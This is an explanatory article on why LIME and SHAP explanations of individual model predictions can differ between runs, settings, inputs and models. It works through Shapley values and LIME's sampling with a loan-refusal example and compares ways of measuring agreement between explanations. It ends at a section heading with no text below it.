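# Reproducibility and stability of local explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP

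## What do LIME and SHAP compute, and what would it mean for them to be reproducible?

LIME and SHAP are two widely used methods for explaining a single prediction of a machine learning model. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in *Why Should I Trust You?*, and Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Both methods run a trained model on altered copies of one input, record how the output changes, and use those changes to compute a score for each feature. In their general forms, they need no access to the model's internals, so the same code works on a neural network or a forest of decision trees.

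Lending is a common example. A bank's model takes facts about an applicant (age, income, savings, the length of the loan) and estimates the probability of default. The bank refuses anyone whose estimate is too high, and a refused applicant will want to know which facts caused the refusal. If the model were a short scoring formula, the bank could find the answer by looking at the formula. It can't do that with a model made of several hundred decision trees, so it uses LIME or SHAP.

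The resulting explanation is *post-hoc*, because a separate procedure produces it after training, and *local*, because it concerns one applicant rather than the whole model. Each feature's score is its *attribution*. An attribution describes how the model's output depends on its inputs, but it does not establish that low savings make people default. Schuster and Boge (2025) warn in *How can we trust opaque systems?* that these methods do not generally reveal causal relations, though they can suggest candidates for testing.

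SHAP can give different explanations for the same prediction when it is run twice. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes an applicant, Alice, whom a credit model refuses with high confidence. In one run of SHAP, her three leading features were the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the duration of the loan. In another, they were her savings, the status of her checking account and her credit history. The two lists have no features in common, although the model, Alice's data and the refusal were the same.

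### How LIME builds an explanation

LIME approximates the complicated model with a simple one that only has to be right near one applicant. It works in four steps:

1. Generate altered copies of the applicant's row, called *perturbations*, often several thousand. Visani, Bagli and colleagues (2020), who applied LIME to credit risk data in *Statistical stability indices for LIME*, describe the usual recipe for tables: draw each feature from a normal distribution fitted to the dataset, independently of the other features. Nothing stops this recipe from pairing an age of 22 with a thirty-year credit history.
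2. Run the model on every perturbation and record its output.
3. Give each perturbation a weight that shrinks with its distance from the real applicant. A setting called the *kernel width* controls how fast it shrinks.
4. Pick a handful of features and fit a linear model to the recorded outputs, counting errors on close perturbations more heavily.

The linear model is the *surrogate*, and its coefficients are the attributions. A loan officer can read a surrogate with five features, but it is only a local explanation. As Ribeiro and colleagues stress, a feature that matters across the whole population may not matter for this applicant, and vice versa.

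The meaning of a LIME coefficient depends on whether numeric features are binned. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) explain in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* that the standard software, by default, divides each numeric feature into four bins and fits the surrogate to bin membership. The attribution then applies to a condition such as "savings between 100 and 500", not to savings as a quantity. Without binning, the coefficient is a slope, the change in the output when the feature moves by one standard deviation.

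### Coalitions and the Shapley value

SHAP uses a formula from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among the players, based on what each group of players could earn on its own. In SHAP, the features are the players and the model's prediction is the proceeds.

A *coalition* is a subset of the features that count as present while the rest count as absent. The *value function*, written $v$, gives the model's output when only a given coalition is present. Most models cannot accept a row with holes in it, so somebody has to decide what "absent" means. Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who brought the idea to machine learning in 2010, retrained the model on every subset of features. That gets expensive quickly. The usual approach now is to fill the holes with values from *background data*, a set of rows that normally come from the training set. For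 the coalition of income and savings, the procedure keeps Alice's income and savings, copies everything else from a background row, runs the model, does the same for every other background row, and averages the outputs:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\big(x_S,\, z^{(k)}_{\text{rest}}\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x_S$ holds Alice's values for the features in coalition $S$, and $z^{(1)}, \dots, z^{(K)}$ are the background rows. Using different background rows changes $v$ and therefore the correct answer.

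Take a model with three features, A, B and C, whose output is the probability of default. Its value function for one applicant is:

| Coalition | none | A | B | C | AB | AC | BC | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $v$ | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

The average output is 0.20 when nothing is known about the applicant and 0.80 when all three features are known. The difference of 0.60 has to be divided among the features. The amount A adds depends on which features are already known: 0.20 if none are, 0.35 if B is, and 0.40 if B and C are. Shapley's solution is to average the amount each feature adds over every order in which the features could become known.

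| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| A, C, B | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| B, A, C | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| B, C, A | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| C, A, B | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| C, B, A | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Average | 0.292 | 0.242 | 0.067 |

The averages are the *Shapley values*, and before rounding they sum to exactly 0.60. The general formula, for a feature $i$ in a set of features $F$, is

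$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

The bracket is what $i$ adds to coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. For A, that gives a weight of 1/3 to arriving first, 1/6 to arriving after B alone, 1/6 to arriving after C alone, and 1/3 to arriving last:

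$$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{3}(0.20) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.35) + \tfrac{1}{6}(0.20) + \tfrac{1}{3}(0.40) = 0.292$$

The figure of 0.292 is an average of what A adds across the six orders, taken over situations that are mostly hypothetical. A does not add 0.292 in any single order, and 0.292 is not the amount by which the risk would fall if A were ordinary. Replacing the applicant's value of A with background values lowers the output by 0.40, from 0.80 to 0.40. The averaging matters because A and B reinforce each other. Alone they add 0.20 and 0.15, but together they add 0.50, and the Shapley value splits the surplus of 0.15 evenly between them. Lundberg and Lee defend this division with a uniqueness theorem, which rests on a short list of axioms.

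Three features make eight coalitions, and the 16 features in Alice's dataset make 65,536. With 100 background rows, evaluating them all would take over six million model runs for Alice alone. When there are too many coalitions to list, KernelSHAP, the SHAP method that works on any model, evaluates a sample of them and estimates all the Shapley values at once with a weighted regression. Hwang and colleagues allowed it at most 1,024 coalitions. Once $v$ is fixed, so is each Shapley value, but the estimate depends on which coalitions are sampled. In the table above, for example, using only the order A, C, B would rank B ahead of A. Some kinds of SHAP avoid sampling. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) points out that a given logistic regression model always gets the same SHAP explanation.

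### Five things that "stability" can mean

Researchers have not agreed on what a stable explanation is. In *A Survey on the Robustness of Feature Importance and Counterfactual Explanations*, Mishra, Dutta and colleagues (2021) reviewed methods popular in finance and found that researchers use "robustness", "sensitivity" and "stability" for overlapping ideas. These terms refer to at least five comparisons.

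| What changes | What stays the same | What a refused applicant would ask |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random draw | Model, input, method, settings | Would I get these reasons if you ran it again? |
| The method's settings | Model, input, method | Would another analyst's configuration give these reasons? |
| The input, slightly | Model, method, settings | Would someone almost identical to me get these reasons? |
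| The model, through retraining | Input, method, settings | Will these reasons survive the next update? |
| The method | Model, input | Would LIME and SHAP give the same reasons? |

Agreement between reruns, or *run-to-run stability*, is the nearest thing to reproducibility in the ordinary scientific sense. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, call it the most important property an explanation technique can have. They ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast cancer dataset, with 1,000 perturbations and five selected features per run, and only three features were selected in every run. Ribeiro and colleagues had described LIME as fairly robust to sampling noise, reasoning that distant perturbations get little weight. Visani and colleagues remark that an analyst who runs LIME once and likes the result will never see the instability.

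Reruns sometimes agree exactly. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, explained 50 test cases from each of four datasets, 50 times per case. With a random forest as the model, SHAP's scores on two of the datasets were the same in every run, down to decimal precision. The difference from Alice's case is probably due in part to the background data. Conti and colleagues gave LIME and SHAP the same background dataset, while Hwang and colleagues drew new background rows for each run. "Rerun" seems a fairer term for this than "change of settings" when an analyst samples a hundred rows afresh and keeps no record of them, because the choice of rows is left to chance.

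Fixing the random seed is worth doing because it makes the numbers repeat exactly, so someone else can check the calculation. It doesn't show which of Alice's lists to believe, since another seed would have produced the other list just as consistently.

Settings include the kernel width, the number of perturbations and the choice of background data. Mishra and colleagues also count the random seed as a setting, which blurs the distinction between rerunning a method and changing its settings. The way a feature is represented can matter too. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, trained a random forest on census data, froze it, and then replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of its bin, using three, five or ten bins. Patel first measured how much the explanations changed when only the seed changed, a quantity known as the *noise floor*. In four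 of the six binning conditions, LIME's raw score for age changed no more than the noise floor. Without this baseline, a reader would have attributed to binning changes that LIME produces anyway. The same mistake is possible when comparing two inputs, two models or two methods, so run-to-run stability needs to be measured first.

An explanation method has *input stability* if similar inputs get similar explanations. The classic source is *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018), which argues that explanations should have this property and measures how much an explanation changes relative to the change in the input. On a toy problem, LIME and SHAP were both stable for a linear classifier, but for a small neural network both gave noticeably different explanations for some neighbouring points. Input stability can fail even without randomness. Garreau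 and von Luxburg show that with LIME's default binning, the explanation depends only on which bins the input falls into, apart from sampling noise. Two applicants in the same bins therefore get the same explanation, but a tiny difference in savings that crosses a bin boundary can produce a completely different one.

Applicants may well assume input stability. In *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) consider a 32-year-old woman whose bank advises her to raise her account balance by $10,000. They expect her to infer that people of similar age, salary and balance would get much the same advice. For a complicated model that may be false, and she cannot check. The advice is a counterfactual explanation, which names a change that would reverse the decision, and not an attribution. But someone given an attribution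 could make the same inference.

A failure of input stability may not always be a defect. If the model's predictions vary erratically among similar applicants, a smooth explanation would hide this. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola raise this point and answer that whether the instability is a defect depends on what the explanation is for. Someone debugging the model wants to see the erratic behaviour, while someone trying to learn about lending wants to know which features the model relies on consistently.

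The same doubt is stronger for retrained models. Many models can fit the same data about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. In experiments on deep networks, *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) reports cases where models with nearly identical accuracy relied on different subsets of the input features. If two models use different features, accurate explanations of them should differ. A bank that retrains its model every quarter may therefore find new reasons for old refusals because the model has changed, not because SHAP is at fault. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) distinguishes retraining the same architecture with a new seed from using a different kind of model, such as trees instead of a linear formula. Two kinds of model may classify an applicant identically but require different changes for her to be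 approved.

Different explanation methods can also disagree with each other. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 21 said they had often run into this. One recalled a loan denial in which one explanation showed bankruptcy contributing to the refusal and another showed it counting against the refusal. Twenty-four thought the raw scores from different methods were not comparable, because a LIME score is a regression coefficient and a SHAP score is a share of the output.

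The three-feature example confirms them. An ordinary linear regression fitted to its eight outputs, with equal weight on each, gives coefficients of 0.2875 for A, 0.2375 for B and 0.0625 for C. These are close to the Shapley values but not equal to them, and they sum to 0.5875 instead of 0.60. Neither calculation involves sampling. The difference arises because the two procedures weight the same eight outputs differently, so more computation would not remove it.

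Two reviews of the field have tried to clarify the terminology. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) uses "consistency" for identical inputs and "continuity" for similar ones. *Unifying VXAI* (2025) keeps this distinction and notes that few authors consider consistency explicitly.

### Why a stable explanation can still be wrong

A program that ignored the bank's model and printed "savings, income, age" for every applicant would give the same explanation on every rerun, for every neighbour and after every retraining. It would still be worthless because it lacks *fidelity*, a close match between the explanation and what the model computes.

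Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, gave each property its own measure. Their sensitivity score is the largest change in the explanation when the input moves within a small radius. Their infidelity score treats the explanation as a forecast. Make a substantial change $I$ to the input $x$, use the attributions $\Phi$ to predict how far the output will move, and compare the prediction with what happens:

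$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I^{\top}\Phi - (f(x) - f(x-I))\big)^2\Big]$$

The explanation with the best possible sensitivity score, they point out, is a constant one, and they call it vacuous.

We can apply a simplified version of the infidelity test to the three-feature example by removing one feature at a time from the full set and comparing the fall in output with that feature's score. The output falls by 0.40 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.10 for C. A procedure that always divides the total equally gives each feature 0.20. Its scores never vary between runs and sum to the correct 0.60, but their mean squared error is about 0.024. The Shapley values have a smaller error of about 0.008, which isn't zero because a single number per feature can't capture how A and B work together.

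A procedure can also be unstable but correct on average. If it picked one of the six orders at random and reported that row of the table, A's score would be 0.20 half the time and 0.35 or 0.40 otherwise, but its average over many runs would approach the Shapley value. Averaging more runs reduces this instability, but it can't correct a flaw in the quantity being estimated. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's coefficients converge to fixed values as the number of perturbations grows. For a linear model, those values are proportional to the model's own coefficients, as one would hope. For a model built from decision trees, they can contain misleading artefacts, which remain however many perturbations are used.

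Condensing SHAP's background data into a few cluster centres can have a similar effect. Hwang and colleagues found that this made reruns agree better, but the explanations could be far from those based on the full background data.

Agreement between LIME and SHAP does not prove fidelity either. Schuster and Boge accept that every available method might give the same wrong explanation. This could happen with LIME and SHAP because both, in their usual forms, query the model on rows that could not describe a real applicant. If the model behaves strangely on such rows, both sets of scores will reflect that behavior.

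Yeh and colleagues found that moderate averaging of an explanation over a small neighbourhood usually improved both sensitivity and fidelity. Severe instability is also evidence of low fidelity. With $v$ fixed and no ties, Alice has only one correct set of three leading features, so at least one of her two lists must be wrong. Both lists could be correct only if the new background rows changed $v$ between the runs. Each list would then be the answer to a slightly different question, and nobody told Alice which question the bank had asked.

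## How is agreement between two explanations measured, and how much disagreement is too much?

Alice's two lists had no features in common, so nobody needs a formula to see that they disagree. Most pairs of runs differ less than that, and whether they count as agreeing depends on the measure. Suppose SHAP explains one refusal twice:

| | Savings | Income | Age | Loan duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
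| First run | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| Second run | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

The strictest test is whether the two runs are identical. This pair fails it, but so would a pair that differed only in the sixth decimal place. According to a catalogue of explanation metrics from DFKI, a German AI research centre, some researchers count the fraction of identical reruns, while others compute a distance or similarity between runs.

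### Why distance and rank can give opposite verdicts

Euclidean distance, also called $\ell_2$ distance, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in the attributions. Here it is $\sqrt{0.02^2 + 0.02^2} = 0.028$, which is small beside the leading score of 0.30. But a bank that reports two main reasons would give savings and income after the first run, and savings and loan duration after the second. The two lists contain three distinct features and share one, so their top-2 overlap is one third. The order changes because income, age and loan duration are so nearly tied that a shift of 0.02 is enough to reorder them.

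If the second run had instead given 0.50, 0.06, 0.05 and 0.02, the total and the order would match the first run exactly, but the distance would be 0.23, about eight times larger. Savings' share of the total would have risen from just under half to almost four fifths.

| Measure | Near-tied features change places | Scores shift, order holds |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance (0 = identical) | 0.028 | 0.23 |
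| Top-2 overlap (1 = identical) | 0.33 | 1 |
| Spearman correlation (1 = identical) | 0.20 | 1 |
| Kendall's W (1 = identical) | 0.60 | 1 |
| Rank-biased overlap (1 = identical) | 0.86 | 1 |

In experiments, the sizes of feature scores and their order do not always change together. *MCIR* (2026) reports that even small changes in magnitude can change the order of features, while Patel found SHAP scores that moved well beyond the noise even though the top-three lists hardly changed.

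### What each ranking measure leaves out

Top-k overlap depends on the choice of k. For the first pair, it is 1 for the top feature, one third for the top two, one half for the top three and 1 for all four. It does not reflect the order of features within the list. It can also miss a change of sign, because researchers usually rank features by the absolute size of their attributions. A feature that goes from +0.12 to −0.12 keeps its place, although it has switched from raising the estimated risk to lowering it.

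*Spearman correlation* compares the complete rankings. If $d_i$ is the number of places feature $i$ moves and there are $n$ features without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Income and loan duration each move two places, so $\rho = 1 - 48/60 = 0.20$. The formula gives every rank equal weight, which is a problem with longer lists. If the top three of the 16 features in Alice's dataset changed places with the next three, Spearman correlation would still be 0.92, but the top-3 overlap would be zero.

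*Kendall's W* handles any number of runs at once. Add up each feature's ranks over $m$ runs. If the runs agree, the totals are far apart, and if they don't, the totals bunch together. With $S$ as the sum of squared deviations of the totals from their mean,

$$W = \frac{12\,S}{m^2(n^3-n)}$$

In the example, the totals are 2, 6, 6 and 6, which gives $S = 12$ and $W = 0.60$. *BayLIME* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) used W to score repeated LIME explanations. W depends only on ranks, so it can't distinguish explanations that rank features in the same order but give them different scores. *BayLIME* therefore added a second index that weights the variation in each feature's rank by the feature's importance.

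*Rank-biased overlap*, or RBO, gives more weight to the top of the list. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, proposed it for incomplete rankings such as search results. At each depth $\ell$, take the fraction $A_\ell$ of the first $\ell$ features that both lists contain, then average these fractions with weights that shrink by a factor $p$ at each step. For complete rankings of $d$ features, Hwang and colleagues use

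$$\text{RBO} = (1-p)\sum_{\ell=1}^{d} p^{\ell-1}A_\ell + p^d, \qquad p = 1 - \tfrac{1}{d}$$

With four features, swapping the top two gives an RBO of 0.75, and swapping the bottom two gives 0.95. Spearman correlation is 0.80 in both cases. *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (2023) prefers RBO to top-k overlap for LIME explanations of text because of this sensitivity to position.

Two complete rankings always contain the same features, so this version of RBO never reaches zero. Even a total reversal of four features scores 0.52, so the 0.86 in the table indicates less agreement than it seems to. Ties also complicate RBO, and Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, call the existing treatment superficial and incomplete. A LIME surrogate that keeps five features out of 100 leaves 95 tied at zero, and if the software orders them arbitrarily, that order affects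 the score.

The choice of measure makes a large difference on real explanations too. In *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models*, Burger, Walter and colleagues (2025) changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked" in a patient's description of heartburn. The similarity between the LIME explanations for the original and edited descriptions was 0.75 under RBO with $p = 0.5$, and ranged from 0.10 to 0.90 under eight other measures.

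### Two indices made for LIME

LIME first selects features and then estimates their coefficients, and either step can vary between runs. Visani and colleagues therefore proposed an index for each step, both on a scale from 0 to 100.

For each pair of runs, the *Variables Stability Index* (VSI) divides the number of features both surrogates selected by the number each was allowed to select, then averages the results over all pairs as a percentage. It resembles top-k overlap but uses a different denominator, so two lists of two features that have one in common score 50 rather than 33. If LIME keeps every feature, VSI is always 100, regardless of how stable the explanations are.

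The *Coefficients Stability Index* (CSI) starts from a 95% confidence interval for each coefficient in each run. For each feature, it takes the pairs of runs that both selected the feature and finds the share whose intervals overlap. The index is the average of these shares.

CSI can be high even when the coefficients vary a lot, because wide intervals overlap more readily than narrow ones. If the standard errors are accurate, the intervals from two independent runs will fail to overlap only about 0.6% of the time, whatever the size of those errors. A CSI near 100 therefore means that the coefficients vary no more than the regression's own error estimates predict, so the width of the intervals needs checking as well.

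The indices are quick to compute. Visani and colleagues ran LIME ten times on one borrower in a credit model, with seven features per explanation, and got both indices in under 12 seconds on a laptop. The indices were high with one configuration and low with a badly chosen kernel width and regression penalty.

### What a score should be compared with

Whether a top-3 overlap of 0.5 is good depends on the number of features. If two runs each picked three features at random out of 16, their overlap would average 0.12, so 0.5 is about four times the chance level. The chance level rises to 0.26 with eight features and 0.63 with four, where 0.5 is the lowest possible overlap. Kendall's W also needs to be compared with chance, because it averages $1/m$ for unrelated rankings from $m$ runs. That average is 0.1 for ten runs and 0.5 for two, so the 0.60 in the example is barely better than chance.

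One remedy is to divide the overlap by the level expected from chance. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), which studies a different kind of explanation, reports top-k overlap this way and calls the result "lift". But beating chance is a low bar for two runs of the same method on the same model and applicant, which should agree much more than two random selections of features would.

Hwang and colleagues built a stricter reference for rankings from the *Mallows model*, which generates noisy copies of a central ranking. The probability of a copy is proportional to $q$ raised to the number of feature pairs that are in the wrong order. At $q = 0.4$, a copy with one pair reversed is 0.4 times as likely as the central ranking, and a copy with two reversed is 0.16 times as likely. For $q$ values of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5, they drew 20,000 pairs of copies each and averaged the disagreement between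 the two copies in each pair. They used the lowest of the three averages as the threshold.

For the size of attributions they used a *Dirichlet distribution*, which splits a fixed total at random among the features. On average, a fraction $\rho$ of the total $T$ goes to a leading group of $r$ features out of $d$, and a concentration parameter $\kappa$ controls how closely individual splits follow that average. (This $\rho$ is unrelated to Spearman's.) The reference is the root-mean-square distance between two independent splits:

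$$T\,\sqrt{\frac{2(1-c)}{\kappa+1}}, \qquad c = \frac{(1-\rho)^2}{d-r} + \frac{\rho^2}{r}$$

Here $c$ is the sum of the features' squared average shares, which is larger when a few features dominate. With 16 features, a leading group of five and their central settings ($T = 0.4$, $\rho = 0.7$, $\kappa = 10$), $c$ is about 0.16. Across all the settings they tried, it ranges from about 0.13 to 0.22.

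These baselines are reference points, and Hwang and colleagues say they are not significance tests. The range of values comes from varying the parameters, so it isn't a confidence interval, and crossing the threshold has no fixed false-positive rate. Because the researchers chose the central parameters to match the variability they saw in SHAP explanations, the baselines can identify explanations that are unusually unstable for SHAP but can't establish that ordinary SHAP variability is acceptable.

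The two baselines also differ greatly in strictness. Alice's largest attribution, taking the median of five runs, was 0.055. If a second run cut three features from 0.055 to zero and moved their scores to three others, her leading reasons would be completely different, yet the distance would be 0.135, hardly above the lowest Dirichlet reference. The Mallows threshold for her dataset is a top-3 disagreement (one minus the overlap) of 0.298. Replacing a single feature produces a disagreement of 0.5, so any change in the three features exceeds the threshold. This partly explains why Hwang and colleagues found almost no excess disagreement by distance but a great deal by top-3 overlap. For a bank that sends applicants three reasons, the stricter Mallows threshold seems right, because an applicant may act on whichever three she receives.

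Another kind of reference is the noise floor, which is how much an explanation changes when only the random seed changes. It requires no invented distribution. Patel compared every pair of repeated runs, took the median change as the typical noise, and counted a change as large if it exceeded the 95th percentile of these changes. Between repeated runs, the attribution for age changed by a median of 0.09% of the total attribution with KernelSHAP and 0.44% with LIME. A noise floor must therefore come from the same method, with the same number of samples, as the comparison it is used for.

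Burger and colleagues searched for small rewordings of tweets that would push the similarity of two LIME explanations below 30%. They succeeded 95% of the time with a similarity measure based on Kendall's tau, which is sensitive to small changes in order, but never with rank-biased overlap (RBO) at $p = 0.9$. They attribute the 95% success rate mainly to LIME's own instability, with the rewording contributing little.

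A change below the noise floor may still be real. Patel compared the original and altered data using the same seed, so both explanations shared their random draws and much of the noise cancelled. The floor came from runs with different seeds, where the noise doesn't cancel. A result below it means that someone comparing two ordinary runs could not distinguish the effect from noise. When the question is whether reruns agree, the noise floor can't be the standard for how much noise is acceptable, because it is what is being tested.

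### Comparing the gap between features with the noise

Conti and colleagues avoid an outside baseline by asking whether the features are far enough apart for their order to survive the noise. They run the explainer many times and estimate a distribution of attributions for each feature. For two features with distributions $p$ and $q$, the separability is

$$d(p,q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p,q)}{\int \max(p,q)}$$

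The separability of two features is 0 when their distributions coincide and 1 when they don't overlap. An explanation is *k-stable* if $k$ is the largest number of leading features for which every pair has a separability above a chosen threshold, here 0.9.

That threshold has a concrete meaning if attributions follow normal distributions with a common standard deviation $\sigma$. For a gap $\Delta$ between the two averages, Conti and colleagues derive

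$$d = \frac{2\Phi(z)-1}{\Phi(z)}, \qquad z = \frac{\Delta}{2\sigma}$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Setting $d = 0.9$ gives a gap of about 2.7 standard deviations. If the errors in the two scores are independent, features that far apart would change places in about 3% of runs. Take the first run at the start of this section as the true averages. Savings leads income by 0.18, and that lead would pass with a standard deviation as high as 0.067. Income leads age by only 0.01, which would need a standard deviation below 0.004.

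They tested LIME, SHAP, the counterfactual method DiCE and a random explainer on datasets about diabetes, heart disease, mobile phone prices and customer churn, with four kinds of model. SHAP was generally the most stable. With random forests, its $k$ was at least as large as LIME's for 74% of heart disease cases and 96% of mobile phone cases. The reverse held for 36% and 16%, respectively, because ties count for both methods. On the other two datasets, SHAP's $k$ was larger in every case. The fixed background data probably helped SHAP.

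The main experiments used 50 runs per case, but using fewer runs changed the results for the three real explainers little. The exception was the mobile phone data, where five runs made the features look better separated than they were. Five runs are probably enough for a first check but not for a formal claim.

High separability doesn't always mean a reliable order, because two features with the same average can score close to 1 if one varies far more than the other. Low separability may also be correct, since two features that matter equally have no true order.

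SHAP's lead over LIME in these tests may also depend on the models tested. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) found that the stability ranking of three chest X-ray classifiers differed between two explanation methods, and they argue that a stability score applies only to a particular combination of model and method. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) supports this for tabular data, reporting that with random forests, a SHAP stability score shared about 52% of its variance with the stability of the model's predictions.

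Separability can also help decide how many reasons to report. Conti and colleagues checked whether LIME's top features, as a group, were clearly separate from the rest. On the churn data, the top six met this standard in about 60% of cases, but the top four did in only about 30%. A company that insisted on four reasons would often cut the list between features that LIME had not clearly separated, and the next run might well rank a different feature fourth.

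## Why does LIME give different answers when it is run twice?

Each time LIME runs, it draws new random perturbations and fits the surrogate to them. The LIME package sets no random seed by default, so two runs on the same applicant use different perturbations. The surrogate's coefficients then differ slightly, which can change which features the applicant sees if several are nearly tied.

### How LIME generates perturbations from a table

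LIME's four default bins for a numeric feature each hold a quarter of the training rows. Say the boundaries for savings are 100, 500 and 2,000, and the applicant has 300. To build one perturbation, LIME does the following for each feature separately:

1. It picks one of the four bins at random, with roughly equal probability.
2. It draws a value inside that bin, from a normal distribution that has the mean and spread of the training rows there and stops at the bin's edges.
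3. It records a 1 if the bin is the applicant's own and a 0 if it isn't.

All the randomness comes from steps 1 and 2. The bank's model receives the drawn values, but the surrogate receives only the ones and zeros. The surrogate therefore gets the same input for savings of 110 and 490, even if the model's predictions for them are very different.

LIME then gives each perturbation a weight:

$$\pi = \exp\left(\frac{-\lVert \mathbf{1}-z\rVert^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

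Here $z$ is the perturbation's row of ones and zeros, $\mathbf{1}$ is the applicant's row, which is all ones, and $\nu$ is the kernel width. The squared distance is the number of features whose bin differs from the applicant's.

With 16 features, as in Alice's dataset, a typical perturbation has 12 in other bins. The package's default width is 0.75 times the square root of the number of features, or 3 here, so the typical weight is $e^{-12/18}$, or 0.51. Even a row with every feature in another bin gets 0.41. Garreau and von Luxburg give the default as $\sqrt{0.75d}$ for $d$ features, which is slightly wider and would make the weights even more equal. These defaults therefore do not give distant perturbations the low weights that Ribeiro and colleagues expected to protect LIME from sampling noise.

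Finally, LIME finds the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \pi_i\Big(f(x_i) - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j z_{ij}\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_j \beta_j^2$$

The second term is a ridge penalty, which pulls the coefficients towards zero. By default, its strength $\lambda$ is 1, which is tiny compared with the combined weight of the 5,000 perturbations (about a half each at the default width), so the penalty makes almost no difference.

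### How chance reaches the coefficients

LIME's coefficients vary between runs because its surrogate, a weighted sum of ones and zeros, doesn't fit the bank's model exactly, so the coefficients depend on which sample LIME draws. If the model's output were exactly such a sum, any reasonably large sample would give the same coefficients, apart from a slight effect of the penalty. The model itself adds no noise, since it normally gives the same output for the same row.

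To see how, let $\beta$ be the coefficients LIME would reach with unlimited perturbations, and let $r_i$ be the amount by which that ideal surrogate misses the model's output on row $i$. Ignoring the penalty, the coefficients from an actual run are

$$\hat\beta = \beta + (Z^{\top}WZ)^{-1}Z^{\top}W\,r$$

where $Z$ holds the ones and zeros and $W$ the weights. The misses come from interactions between features and from differences within a bin. With unlimited rows they cancel out. In a sample of 5,000 they don't quite cancel: the rows in the applicant's savings bin may happen to include a few too many with high outputs, and the regression credits the excess to savings.

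When the weights are nearly equal, the standard error of a coefficient is about $2.3\,s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the residuals. Suppose $s$ is 0.2 and two features have true coefficients of 0.06 and 0.05.

| Perturbations | Standard error of each coefficient | Runs that rank the two features the wrong way round |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.015 | 31% |
| 5,000 | 0.0065 | 14% |
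| 25,000 | 0.003 | under 1% |

Halving the gap between the features would quadruple the number of perturbations needed for the same reliability. If the features were exactly tied, no number of perturbations would make their ranking stable. The square-root rate in this calculation agrees with a theorem for linear models and a slightly simplified LIME in *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020).

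### Feature selection and near-ties

An explanation with 30 coefficients is hard to read, so LIME keeps only a few. The original procedure of Ribeiro and colleagues selects features with LASSO, a regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then fits an ordinary least-squares regression to the features that remain.

In the selection process Zhou and colleagues describe, all coefficients start at zero, so the *residual*, the part of the output still unexplained, is initially the output minus its average. The feature most strongly correlated with the residual enters first. Its coefficient grows, which shrinks its correlation with the residual, until another feature is equally correlated and enters too. This continues until the required number of features have entered.

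Each step depends only on which correlation is larger, so a feature at 0.201 beats one at 0.200. If $\hat c_1$ and $\hat c_2$ are the two estimated correlations, their difference varies from sample to sample with a variance of approximately

$$\frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2-2\sigma_{12}}{n}$$

where $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are the variances of the row-by-row products behind each correlation and $\sigma_{12}$ is their covariance. The discrepancy between one run and the next has twice this variance, because both runs are random. Zhou and colleagues use this result in S-LIME, which adds perturbations until the winner at each step is statistically clear.

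Picking a different feature early can also change later picks, because the residual depends on the features already selected. This effect is probably modest for tabular data, because LIME draws each feature independently, so accounting for one feature, such as savings, leaves the other features' correlations with the residual nearly unchanged. The visible changes are mostly in the order of the list and at the cut-off, where the explanation includes one of two nearly equal features and omits the other.

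For text, however, Mardaoui and Garreau (2021) explain in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* that LIME first picks how many distinct words to delete from a document, with every number equally likely, and then deletes that many at random. Some perturbations lose almost every word and others almost none, so in a long document the presence of one word has a correlation of about one third with the presence of any other, before weighting. Adding one word to the surrogate therefore changes the residual correlations of all the others.

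LASSO is now only an option in the package. By default, LIME uses forward selection for explanations of up to six features, which adds features one at a time and has the same weakness when they are nearly tied. For longer explanations, it fits all the features at once and keeps those with the largest coefficients. This way one choice can't affect the next, but features near the cut-off can still change between runs.

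### What repeated runs look like
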